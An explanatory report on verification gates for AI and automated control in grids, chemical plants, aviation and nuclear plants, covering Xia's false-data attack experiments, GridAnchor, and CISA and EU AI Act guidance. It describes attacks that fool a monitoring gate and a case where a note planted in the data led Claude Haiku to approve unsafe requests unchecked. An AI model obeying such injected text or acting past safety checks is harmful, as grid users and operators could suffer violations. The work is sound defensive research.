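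The feeder was a standard test network with 123 nodes, to which Xia added 26 solar systems with a total capacity of 8.13 MW. The simulated operator could not see the true voltages and had to estimate them from a few grid sensors, load forecasts, network records and solar system data sent through outside companies' cloud services.

Xia generated 1,654 requests, all deliberately close to the limit. A safe request would bring the highest voltage to between 104% and 104.95%, and an unsafe one to between 105.05% and 106.5%. Some requests came with false solar data, some with errors in the network records and some with neither.

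The ordinary gate simulated each request on a digital twin and ran two standard tests for bad data, including the chi-square test. With unfalsified data, it approved 3% of unsafe requests and refused 3% of safe ones. When coordinated false data changed the estimated voltages while hardly affecting the residuals, the gate approved 95% of 147 unsafe requests.

Xia's alternative adds readings from four customers' smart meters, which reach the operator through a different channel. It adds the voltage rise that the twin predicts to the actual voltage at each meter, and refuses the request if the total exceeds the limit. Otherwise, it tries a quarter or half of the requested change and checks that the voltage rises as predicted. If any check fails, the request goes to a human operator.

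| Gate | Unsafe requests approved with false data | Safe requests refused with honest data |
|---|---|---|
| Twin and bad-data tests | 95% | 3% |
| The same, with a 0.5% safety margin | 71% | 51% |
| The same, with a 1% safety margin | 22% | 100% |
| Second reading from the solar systems, compared with the estimate | 94% | 3% |
| Smart meters, compared with the estimate | 58% | 4% |
| Smart meters, checked directly against the limit | 3.2% | 21% |
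| The same, with a trial step | 3.1% | 22% |

The last gate's 3.1%, based on 147 unsafe requests, has a 95% confidence interval of 1.3% to 7.3%. That gate approved none of the requests that would have exceeded the limit by more than half a percentage point, while the ordinary gate approved 83% of them.

A larger safety margin was a poor substitute for independent evidence, because it blocked most of the attacks only when it also blocked every safe request. Querying the solar systems again barely helped, because the attacker controlled that channel and could repeat the false response.

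### Why the direct check worked better

Comparing the smart meters with the estimate still let through 58% of unsafe requests, even though the meters had only their normal error. Suppose the estimate puts a voltage at 102.9% and the twin predicts a rise of 2 percentage points. The total is 104.9%, so the request looks safe. A meter reads 103.3%, which is 0.4 points above the estimate. This gap is only slightly more than the meter's normal error of about 0.3%, so a comparison raises no alarm. The direct check adds the predicted rise to the meter's reading, gets 105.3%, and refuses the request.

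The operator could instead feed the meter readings into the calculation that estimates the voltages, producing a blended estimate. To compare this method with the direct check, Xia adjusted both to refuse about 10% of safe requests in one set of cases, then tested them on another. The direct check approved 8% of unsafe requests, and the blended estimate approved 32%. Both refused 15% to 18% of safe requests, more than intended. The direct check's 8% is higher than its 3.2% in the table because Xia had relaxed it to refuse fewer safe requests.

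The blended estimate did worse because it fits voltages to all the data, including the false readings. Four correct readings were far outnumbered by false ones that appeared about as accurate, so they typically removed only 16% of the error at the metered points. Even with 16 meters, the blended estimate approved 15% of unsafe requests, about the same as the direct check with one meter.

Giving the solar data much less weight brought the blended estimate down to 10%, which is not clearly different from the direct check's 8%. But the operator has to know in advance which channel to distrust. When the attacker controlled only one group of solar systems, which left plenty of uncompromised data, this version of blending approved about 8 percentage points fewer unsafe requests than the direct check did.

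The choice of meters also mattered. Xia's gate reads the meters where the twin predicts the largest rise. When the gate instead read meters at the points with the highest estimated voltages, false data could keep it from checking the dangerous ones, and unsafe approvals rose from 3.2% to 15%.

### What still got through

These first attacks targeted the ordinary gate. Xia then let the attacker choose attacks for each gate, knowing its settings and which meters it would read. The direct check used a measured voltage instead of an estimated one, but it still relied on the twin to predict the rise, and that prediction depended partly on the solar systems' own data. During development, attacks that exploited this dependence got 87% of unsafe requests through the new gate.

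Xia closed this route by calculating the rise from the limits the operator had set, which the attacker could not change. On new cases, attacks aimed at the corrected gate got 20% of unsafe requests through, compared with 11% for attacks aimed at the ordinary gate. The blended estimate approved 78% of unsafe requests when attacks targeted it. The 20% applies to the attacks Xia tried, and a more inventive attacker might get more through.

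Accidental errors in the records were harder to remove. Feeders usually carry power on three conductors, called phases, and in some cases the records listed a solar system on the wrong one. In those cases, the ordinary gate approved 42% of unsafe requests. The direct check reduced this to 28%, and adding the trial step reduced it to 12%. The smart meters helped less here because the operator used the same faulty records to assign each meter to a phase, so the meters and the twin could fail for the same reason even though the meters were independent of the solar systems' data.

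The trial step helps because it tests the prediction itself, but a small step may cause a change too small to measure. Most of the remaining misses came after trials that made only a quarter of the requested change.

### Language models with and without the gate

Xia also tested whether the same false data would mislead language models. In November 2026, Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 handled requests on the simulated feeder. They could see the estimate, use the twin, read smart meters and try part of a change. Xia did not tell them about the gate but applied it to their decisions afterwards.

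| Condition | Unsafe requests | Violations without the gate | Violations with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| False solar data | 174 | 0 | 0 |
| False data and a note that verification was not required | 87 | 3 | 0 |
| Wrong phase in the records | 69 | 5 | 1 |

A simple program that trusted the estimate would have caused a violation every time the solar data were false. The models usually checked without being told to, reading smart meters in at least 89% of episodes. But one sentence in the data led Haiku to approve two unsafe requests without reading any meters. Sonnet approved one unsafe request after reading twelve meters in the wrong place.

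The outside gate removed seven of the eight violations. Describing the checks in the models' instructions did not have the same effect. When the records were wrong, there were seven violations with the instructions and five without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Without the gate, the models allowed only 68% to 76% of the extra solar power requested in safe cases, while the gate combined with the trusting program allowed 96%.

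In a second trial, Xia gave Haiku and Sonnet the gate's checks as a tool. In half the episodes they could choose whether to use it, and in the other half nothing went ahead without its approval. Given the choice, Haiku used the tool 93% of the time and Sonnet always did. Making it compulsory did not reduce violations. Out of 164 unsafe requests, Haiku had 10 violations with the optional tool and 12 with the compulsory one, and Sonnet had 11 and 14. In nearly all of these violations, the tool had wrongly approved the action, mostly because of faulty phase records.

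A compulsory review helped more in Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi's mathematics experiment, where the models had seldom used the optional checks. A requirement can't correct the check's own mistakes, but it helps when a model would otherwise skip the check. Without the requirement, a program that never used Xia's tool caused 72 violations. The requirement prevented all of them, but it also blocked everything else the program proposed.

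Xia tested one family of models on one feeder, against attackers who did not adapt to the models' checks, so the counts do not predict what would happen on a real grid.

### False claims from correct readings

A model can also draw a false conclusion from correct data. *GridAnchor* (Bahi and Masrur, 2026) studied this in a chain of three small AI systems. The first forecasts supply and demand, the second estimates voltages, and the third, a small language model, sets battery charging and solar and wind output. Each later system uses the previous one's output without checking it. In the worst case, a scaling error in the third system's output pushed the voltage to 106.7% of its nominal value, although every sensor was working.

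GridAnchor is a layer between these systems and the grid. It compares each statement with the measurements and the physics of the network. If it flags a statement, it substitutes a more reliable value and reruns the later systems. If the proposed action still looks wrong, GridAnchor makes the smallest change that should keep the voltages within limits.

Bahi and Masrur inserted false statements into the chain over 16 simulated days. Without protection, an average of 38 false actions per run reached the grid, and voltages were outside their limits in 0.07% of the measurements. With GridAnchor, neither happened. GridAnchor discarded only 8.9% more renewable energy than an ideal controller that knew the true state.

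GridAnchor's detector may have contributed little to this result. Two much simpler detectors, combined with the same correction steps, left voltages outside their limits only 0.0002% of the time. Correcting every action without detecting errors also prevented all violations, but it discarded about 50% more energy than GridAnchor. Detection is therefore useful mainly for avoiding unnecessary corrections and for showing the operator which system went wrong.

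GridAnchor missed most outdated messages that were consistent with one another. It also missed most slow drifts, though many were small enough to fall within its learned error tolerance. It caught only 27% of the forecaster's errors in predicting demand, because an error at one point barely affects the grid's other measurements.

GridAnchor and Xia's gate rest on opposite assumptions. GridAnchor uses the measurements as the standard for judging the AI systems' statements, so a false reading could make a correct statement look wrong. If a grid is exposed to both false readings and faulty models, its operators need to check both.

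### Simulating a recovery action first

Chemical plants can test a model's proposal on a simulator before using it. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, distinguish this from a symbolic check, which compares the proposal with the plant's rules and equipment lists. A symbolic check takes almost no time and can reject a command to a valve that does not exist, but it cannot detect that a permitted temperature is unreachable because the cooling valve is already fully open. A simulation can detect this, but it takes longer, so the model gets fewer attempts. The tutorial recommends giving the model feedback on which limit its proposal broke and by how much, so that the next attempt is more likely to succeed. In this design, the language model never has the authority to carry out an action itself.

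The same team tested the method in *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026). Two older models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, proposed ways to recover from faults in two simulated processes. If the simulator rejected a proposal, the model could try again. After too many failures, an ordinary safety system took over.

| Process | GPT-4.1-mini succeeded | GPT-4o-mini succeeded |
|---|---|---|
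| Mixing tanks | 50 of 50 | 41 of 50 |
| Chemical reactor | 28 of 30 | 23 of 30 |

These figures count a run as a failure if the safety system had to take over, even if the plant stayed safe. Feedback from the simulator sometimes helped. When the reactor's cooling valve was stuck nearly closed, GPT-4.1-mini typically needed two more attempts but succeeded every time. GPT-4o-mini often kept making unsuitable proposals and succeeded in 4 of 10 runs.

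The simulator can test an action only against faults that engineers have already modelled. One of the mixing-tank faults was a faulty sensor, but the agents received a diagnosis from a separate monitoring system and did not have to discover the fault themselves. The results therefore do not show how the agents would handle an undetected sensor fault.

*OperAItor* compared simulation with a check of the plant's operating requirements. When GPT-5 nano proposed the actions, both led to fewer plant stops than a check that only confirmed the command could be carried out. Neither method can show that an action is safe beyond the method's own assumptions. The simulation covered only the next 30 minutes, so it could not reveal a vessel that would run empty hours later. In Alhazmi's chemical-plant trial with Sonnet 5, removing a similar check made no difference, but the model had proposed nothing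 dangerous.

### What a gate costs

Independent evidence usually requires extra sensors, but more sensors lead to more refusals of safe requests. Under the first attacks, Xia's gate approved 19% of unsafe requests with one smart meter, 3% with four and 0.2% with sixteen. Refusals of safe requests rose from 11% with one meter to 37% with sixteen, because each meter is another chance for a small error to cross the limit. Reducing the meters' constant error from 0.5% to 0.1% lowered the direct check's approvals of unsafe requests from 4.0% to 1.4% and its refusals of safe ones from 36% to 9%. A plant that can afford only a few instruments should therefore buy accurate ones.

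*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) points out that a gate that refuses every request is safe but useless. The 22% refusal rate in Xia's experiment is less alarming than it looks, because every safe request was within 1% of the limit. The direct check refused 56% of the safe requests within 0.25% of the limit, but only 1% of those more than 0.75% below it. Xia suggests using the extra checks only when the predicted margin is small. That would save time, but false data could make a small margin look large, and the extra checks would then be skipped.

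Designers can also give a gate milder responses than an emergency stop. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier system for driverless cars in which a simple laser-scanner program checks for obstacles that the main AI has missed and can respond only by stopping the car completely. In the paper's own version, the safety program first reports to the AI which limit it has broken and lets it propose another action. The program overrides the AI only if that action is also unsafe.

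*Certified Control* (2021) describes a further difficulty with a car's gate. The gate should be simple enough to verify, tolerate harmless situations and still detect every real danger. But telling harmless objects from dangerous ones takes sophisticated perception, which makes the gate too complicated to verify. A fuel tank is easier because a float switch near the brim only needs to detect whether the fuel has reached it.

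Checking also takes time. On-demand smart-meter readings take minutes, and the recovery runs by Vyas and colleagues took 33 to 52 seconds on average. These delays are acceptable for a process that changes slowly, but if a tank will overflow in two minutes, the trip should close the valve without waiting for a model or a simulation. *OperAItor* paused the simulated plant while its agents and checks ran, so its results don't include the harm that delay can cause.

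Finally, the gate's own software can crash. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, the action goes ahead when this happens, so that a crash doesn't block legitimate requests. That may be reasonable for an agent that handles cancellations, but at the tank it would let filling continue unchecked, so a failed gate should stop the delivery and alert the operator.

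## How an operator should check a recommendation before acting

If a plant has no gate, or if Xia's gate can't approve a request and passes it on, an operator must decide whether to follow a recommendation that may rest on a false reading. Suppose the tank's gauge shows 19.00 m and a model recommends filling for ten more minutes at full flow, which should bring the level to 19.40 m. The operator can check the recommendation in seven steps.

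1. Name the readings behind the recommendation. Here the main one is the level gauge. The Turkish Airlines pilots knew that their left altimeter was faulty, but this did not help them because they did not know that the autothrottle used it.
2. Find out when someone last verified each reading, and whether the sensor suits the present conditions. A hidden fault becomes more likely as time passes since the last test. Even a sensor in good order can mislead outside its range, which was part of the problem at Texas City.
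3. Look for one piece of independent evidence, such as a hand measurement or the pipeline company's record of the fuel delivered. A second screen that shows the same gauge does not count.
4. Ask what would happen if the reading were false. If the true level is 19.60 m, ten more minutes will fill the tank to the brim unless the trip works. The gauge would have to read about 60 cm low for this to happen, so even a rough estimate from the delivery record might expose the error.
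5. Prefer a reversible or partial step. Halving the flow doubles the time before an overflow. The displayed level should then rise by 2 cm a minute instead of 4, and if it doesn't, the gauge is suspect. A gauge with a constant error would still pass this test.
6. Decide within the time available. The operator should work out the deadline from the worst plausible level, not the displayed one. If the tank might already be at 19.60 m, it could overflow in ten minutes, and the valve may need two of those to stop the flow. An operator who has no answer after eight minutes should already have closed it.
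7. Record the reason for the decision and the evidence behind it. Without such records, managers may not notice a recurring fault, as happened at Buncefield.

### How well the evidence supports each step

Experiments support some of these steps, mostly indirectly. The others rest on engineering judgement and accident reports.

| Step | Main support | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Name the readings | Accident reports | Showing people an aid's working barely helped them reject bad advice |
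| Check the last verification and conditions | Failure records and accident reports | No experiment on operators |
| Seek independent evidence | Theory, and Xia's trials on a simulated grid | The trials tested software, not people |
| Ask what happens if the reading is false | Engineering judgement | No direct test |
| Prefer a partial step | Xia's trial step, which helped when records were wrong | It made almost no difference when the solar data were false |
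| Decide within the time available | Experiments in which hurried people tended to keep their first answer | They demonstrate the problem, not the remedy |
| Record the reason | Accident reports | No direct test |

For the third step, CISA similarly suggests training staff to check an AI system's output against their own senses or other sensor readings, such as vibration, temperature and voltage, and to know what to do if the output is invalid. This is expert advice, and CISA cites no trial of it.

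None of the experiments had operators follow all seven steps, so they do not show how many false readings the procedure would catch. Printing the steps on a card would probably achieve little, since reminders to check did not help the students in Skitka's experiments. Making the checks easy, for instance by showing the date of the gauge's last test beside the recommendation, would probably help more.

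Operators can't spend eight minutes on every recommendation, so the procedure is best kept for actions that would do serious harm if a reading were false, and for cases where something already looks odd.

### A delivery that runs too long

Suppose a delivery has taken longer than expected. A slow pump could explain the delay, but past deliveries suggest a 10% chance that the tank is being overfilled. The gauge reads "normal". The 10% must be based on the delay alone. If it already took the gauge into account, adjusting it for the "normal" reading would count that reading twice.

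With the figures used earlier, a healthy gauge wrongly reads "normal" in 1 of 1,000 overfillings. If the operator ignores the possibility of a stuck gauge, the risk of overfilling is

(0.1 × 0.001) ÷ (0.1 × 0.001 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.00011

or about 0.011%. If the gauge is stuck at "normal" 1% of the time, the risk is

(0.1 × 0.01099) ÷ (0.1 × 0.01099 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.0012

or about 0.12%.

Both risks look small, so the operator needs to compare the cost of an overflow with that of a pause. Suppose an overflow and the explosion that follows would cost $100 million, while stopping the delivery to measure the tank by hand costs $20,000. Pausing is then worthwhile if the risk is above 20,000 ÷ 100,000,000, or 0.02%. The two calculations fall on opposite sides of that line:

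| Chance of overfilling before looking at the gauge | How often the gauge is stuck | Risk after "normal" | Expected loss if filling continues | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Ignored | 0.011% | $11,000 | Continue |
| 10% | 1% | 0.12% | $122,000 | Pause and measure |
| 10% | 0.07% | 0.019% | $19,000 | Continue, narrowly |
| 0.1% (an ordinary delivery) | 1% | 0.0011% | $1,100 | Continue |

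The third row uses the fault rate for a gauge that staff test every month. If they test it yearly, the rate is close to 1%, so the maintenance schedule can change which decision is right in the control room. The last row shows why operators do not need to stop every delivery to measure the tank.

The case for pausing holds even if the figures are rough. If the gauge is stuck 1% of the time, pausing is cheaper than not pausing whenever an overflow would cost more than about $16 million. Pausing would still save money if it prevented only a sixth of the overflows. The 10% chance of overfilling matters more because it is the hardest figure to estimate, but even a 2% chance would justify the pause.

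If the hand measurement also shows a normal level, the operator can usually resume. If such a measurement misses 1 overfilling in 100, for reasons unrelated to the gauge, the risk falls to about 12 in a million and the expected loss to about $1,200. A second pause would then cost more than it saved.

Operators should not have to do this arithmetic while a tank is filling. Managers can use delivery records to find in advance the delay at which the chance of overfilling passes 2%, and set a rule such as "if a delivery runs 15 minutes over, stop and measure by hand, whatever the gauge shows". Where an overflow could kill people, managers may want a stricter limit than the financial loss alone would justify.

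### Minutes and seconds

The seven steps take minutes. The operator of a slowly filling tank usually has that long, but a pilot whose aircraft suddenly pitches down does not, so engineers, managers and crews have to do most of the checking beforehand. They can ask which sensors the automation uses, what it would do if any one of them were wrong, and which instrument would show the error.

Depending on the answers, they can build in an automatic comparison of sensor readings, as the FAA required on the 737 MAX, or set a fixed rule about which source to follow, as ICAO did after Überlingen. They can also give the crew one quick action that removes the false reading, as Airbus did after the first Qantas dives. They should measure how long ordinary crews need to respond in trials, rather than assume a figure, as Boeing did when it allowed three seconds for MCAS.

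CISA urges caution with AI that controls equipment directly, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. It recommends using safety thresholds, alternative sensors or changes of state to bring in a person before the AI goes further. It also recommends minimum performance levels, below which the plant returns to its ordinary automation or to manual control. Manual control works only if staff stay in practice.

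*AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026), a paper on nuclear plants, distinguishes AI used inside the control loop from AI used outside it. The loop contains everything that directly influences the plant in real time, including the operators. Engineers who use AI outside the loop, for example to plan maintenance, have more time to examine its output. A language model that helps engineers search old incident reports has little immediate effect on safety. But if the plant connects it to the control room to advise operators during a disturbance, Bye thinks it should meet the same requirements as any other system in the loop. Mistakes outside the loop can also cause trouble later, since faulty maintenance can leave a fault that operators discover only in an emergency.

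### When waiting is dangerous

At the tank, stopping to check is the safe choice. In emergencies where delay is dangerous, the operator has to weigh the harm of acting on a false reading against the harm of waiting.

Suppose the temperature reading in a chemical reactor is climbing fast, and a model recommends flooding the reactor with coolant, which would ruin a batch worth $200,000. Nine in ten such readings are false. Checking the reading takes three minutes. If it is true, there is a 20% chance that by then the coolant will be too late to prevent a $100 million explosion.

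Flooding the reactor immediately costs $200,000. Waiting saves the batch if the reading is false, but has an expected cost of about 0.1 × 0.2 × $100 million, or $2 million. The operator should therefore flood the reactor before checking the reading, even though the reading is probably false. A colleague can start the check in the meantime. The same reasoning applies to a "PULL UP" warning close to high ground.

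A sensible rule is to require stronger evidence for switching off protective equipment that is already running than for leaving it on. At Three Mile Island, the operators cut back pumps that the reactor needed. MCAS was an exception to this rule because the system itself was the danger. Designers therefore need to tell operators which protective systems can safely stay on when their readings are false. This advice is based on accident reports and engineering judgement, not on experiments.

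If both acting and waiting could be catastrophic, as with a missile warning, no rule of thumb is adequate. The organisation needs to decide beforehand what evidence it will require and how long it can wait for it.

### Who should have final authority

People who agree on all these checks can still disagree about who should decide when a person and an automatic system reach different conclusions.

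Supporters of human authority argue that designers cannot foresee everything. Bye expects that some design assumptions will always fail and concludes that people must stay in the loop, citing the 737 MAX accidents as an example of what can happen when designers neglect the people using a system. *Past Present and Future Applications of AI in the Nuclear Sector* (2025), from the Vienna disarmament research centre VCDNP, also says that people must keep ultimate responsibility for what machines do. A person can also use evidence that the machine doesn't receive, as Petrov did when he doubted the Soviet missile warning.

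This argument assumes that the person has good information, enough time and recent practice. Bye doubts that operators will keep all three as their work shifts from running a plant to monitoring it, and asks whether people who have only ever monitored will be able to step in. Bye suggests, as a "wild idea", having a language model mix bad advice with good to keep operators alert. This might be useful in a training simulator, but in a working control room someone could follow the bad advice.

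Giving automation the final decision within fixed limits is easiest to justify where people cannot respond in time, as when a fighter pilot is unconscious. People also override equipment that is working correctly, as they did at Three Mile Island. Bye describes a model that, once trained, perfectly controlled the level of a tank in the chemical industry, where a conventional controller was unsuitable. To make such a model acceptable in a nuclear plant, engineers would have to restrict it to a few inputs and outputs so they could test it thoroughly, and keep separate safety systems to limit the harm if it failed. Bye does not think emergency shutdown systems are ready for AI.

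Limits on what the automation may do are little protection if it misjudges the situation, as the Qantas A330's stall protection did.

Neither side has a good answer to Birgenair 301, where the captain and the autopilot relied on the same false airspeed. The third position, that neither the person nor the machine may act without independent confirmation, is attractive for such cases. The United States seeks this kind of confirmation for missile warnings. But a real danger may go unanswered if one source is broken or slow, so the requirement suits actions that can wait a little and would be disastrous if taken by mistake.

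To settle the dispute in a particular case, it would help to know how often each side has been right when they disagreed, which few organisations record, and whether some action is safe whoever is right. At the tank, stopping the flow is safe because it does little harm, so the three positions can each apply to a different action. The operator should be free to stop the delivery on suspicion alone, and the trip should close the valve automatically. After a trip, nobody should restart the delivery until a hand measurement has confirmed the level. Pilots in flight have no comparable safe action, so final authority helps them little if they cannot quickly remove a false reading.

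### The 2025 guidance on AI in industrial plants

In guidance published on 3 December 2025, CISA and its partner agencies advised that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, the systems that monitor and control physical equipment. CISA's reasons are that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can invent plausible but false information.

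Alhazmi's later chemical-plant trial weakens the first reason, but only for the kinds of disturbance it tested, which did not include false readings. CISA accepts AI recommendations that support an operator's decision.

Under the guidance, operators should log the AI's inputs and outputs with timestamps, and limit its active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop. They should also know what share of its alarms are false. CISA also wants suppliers to disclose any sign that their AI can give improper advice. The guidance is voluntary.

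### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act will impose legal duties, but the ones that matter most here do not apply yet. The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out what providers of high-risk AI systems must make possible. The people overseeing a system must be able to:

- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
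- disregard, override or reverse that output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- stop it in a safe state.

When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. This is similar to requiring independent confirmation, except that both people may be looking at the same image.

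The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use such systems to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed could present a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. They must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. The last of the seven steps goes beyond this requirement, because the logs need not show why an operator accepted or refused a recommendation.

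Neither article requires an operator to check a reading against independent evidence before acting. Article 26 comes closest, since it requires input data under the user's control to be relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose, but a false level of 15 m from a stuck gauge could meet that requirement.

Both articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

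| Kind of high-risk system | Articles 14 and 26 apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

The critical-infrastructure entry is based on a summary by FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation. Systems on the market before these dates are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

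The July regulation also narrowed the definition of a "safety component", which helps determine whether a system counts as high-risk. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The European Union explains in the preamble that systems meant only for user assistance or convenience do not fulfil a safety function. A supplier might therefore claim that a model advising control-room staff only assists them, even if they rely on it to prevent accidents. The model could still qualify as a safety component, because its failure might endanger people.

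Some critics think the EU AI Act expects too much of individual overseers. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, favours a proposal to make institutions justify and evaluate an AI system before they use it, with democratic review. That would rely less on individual vigilance, but it would not help an operator who has to judge a particular reading.

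### Aviation and nuclear guidance

The AI Act affects aviation indirectly, because EU aviation rules on AI safety components must take account of its design requirements, including Article 14. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests that authorities ask whether the role expected of people is realistic in both normal and abnormal conditions, and who remains responsible when the automation is advanced.

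EASA also links the approval of AI tools used by aviation organisations to independent checking. If people fully and independently verify a tool's output, the tool may need no formal qualification. If they rely on the output for safety without such a check, the tool must qualify at a level that matches the risk. Companies therefore have a practical reason to include the third of the seven steps, provided that people actually verify the output rather than just sign it off.

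Some future systems may have nobody to check their recommendations. In June 2026, EASA proposed guidance that extends to advanced automation whose human user is remote or absent during the operation. If nobody can check the recommendations, any independent evidence would have to reach the automation directly.

Nuclear regulators have mostly started from their existing rules. A data scientist at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) said its regulations were flexible enough to adapt to AI, according to Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025). The NRC has still identified eight categories of possible gaps, including "implied manual actions", which presumably covers rules that assume a person does the work.

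Bye argues that safety requirements should stay the same whatever technology a plant uses. A model that is right 94% of the time may be good enough elsewhere, but nuclear process control needs failure rates of around one in a million. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* describes an exercise in which regulators, operators and developers considered a hypothetical AI system that monitors a plant's live data for inconsistencies. The participants wanted the system to give explanations that people could measure and audit. They also concluded that explanations alone are not enough where the safety stakes are high, and that plants would still need several layers of defence.
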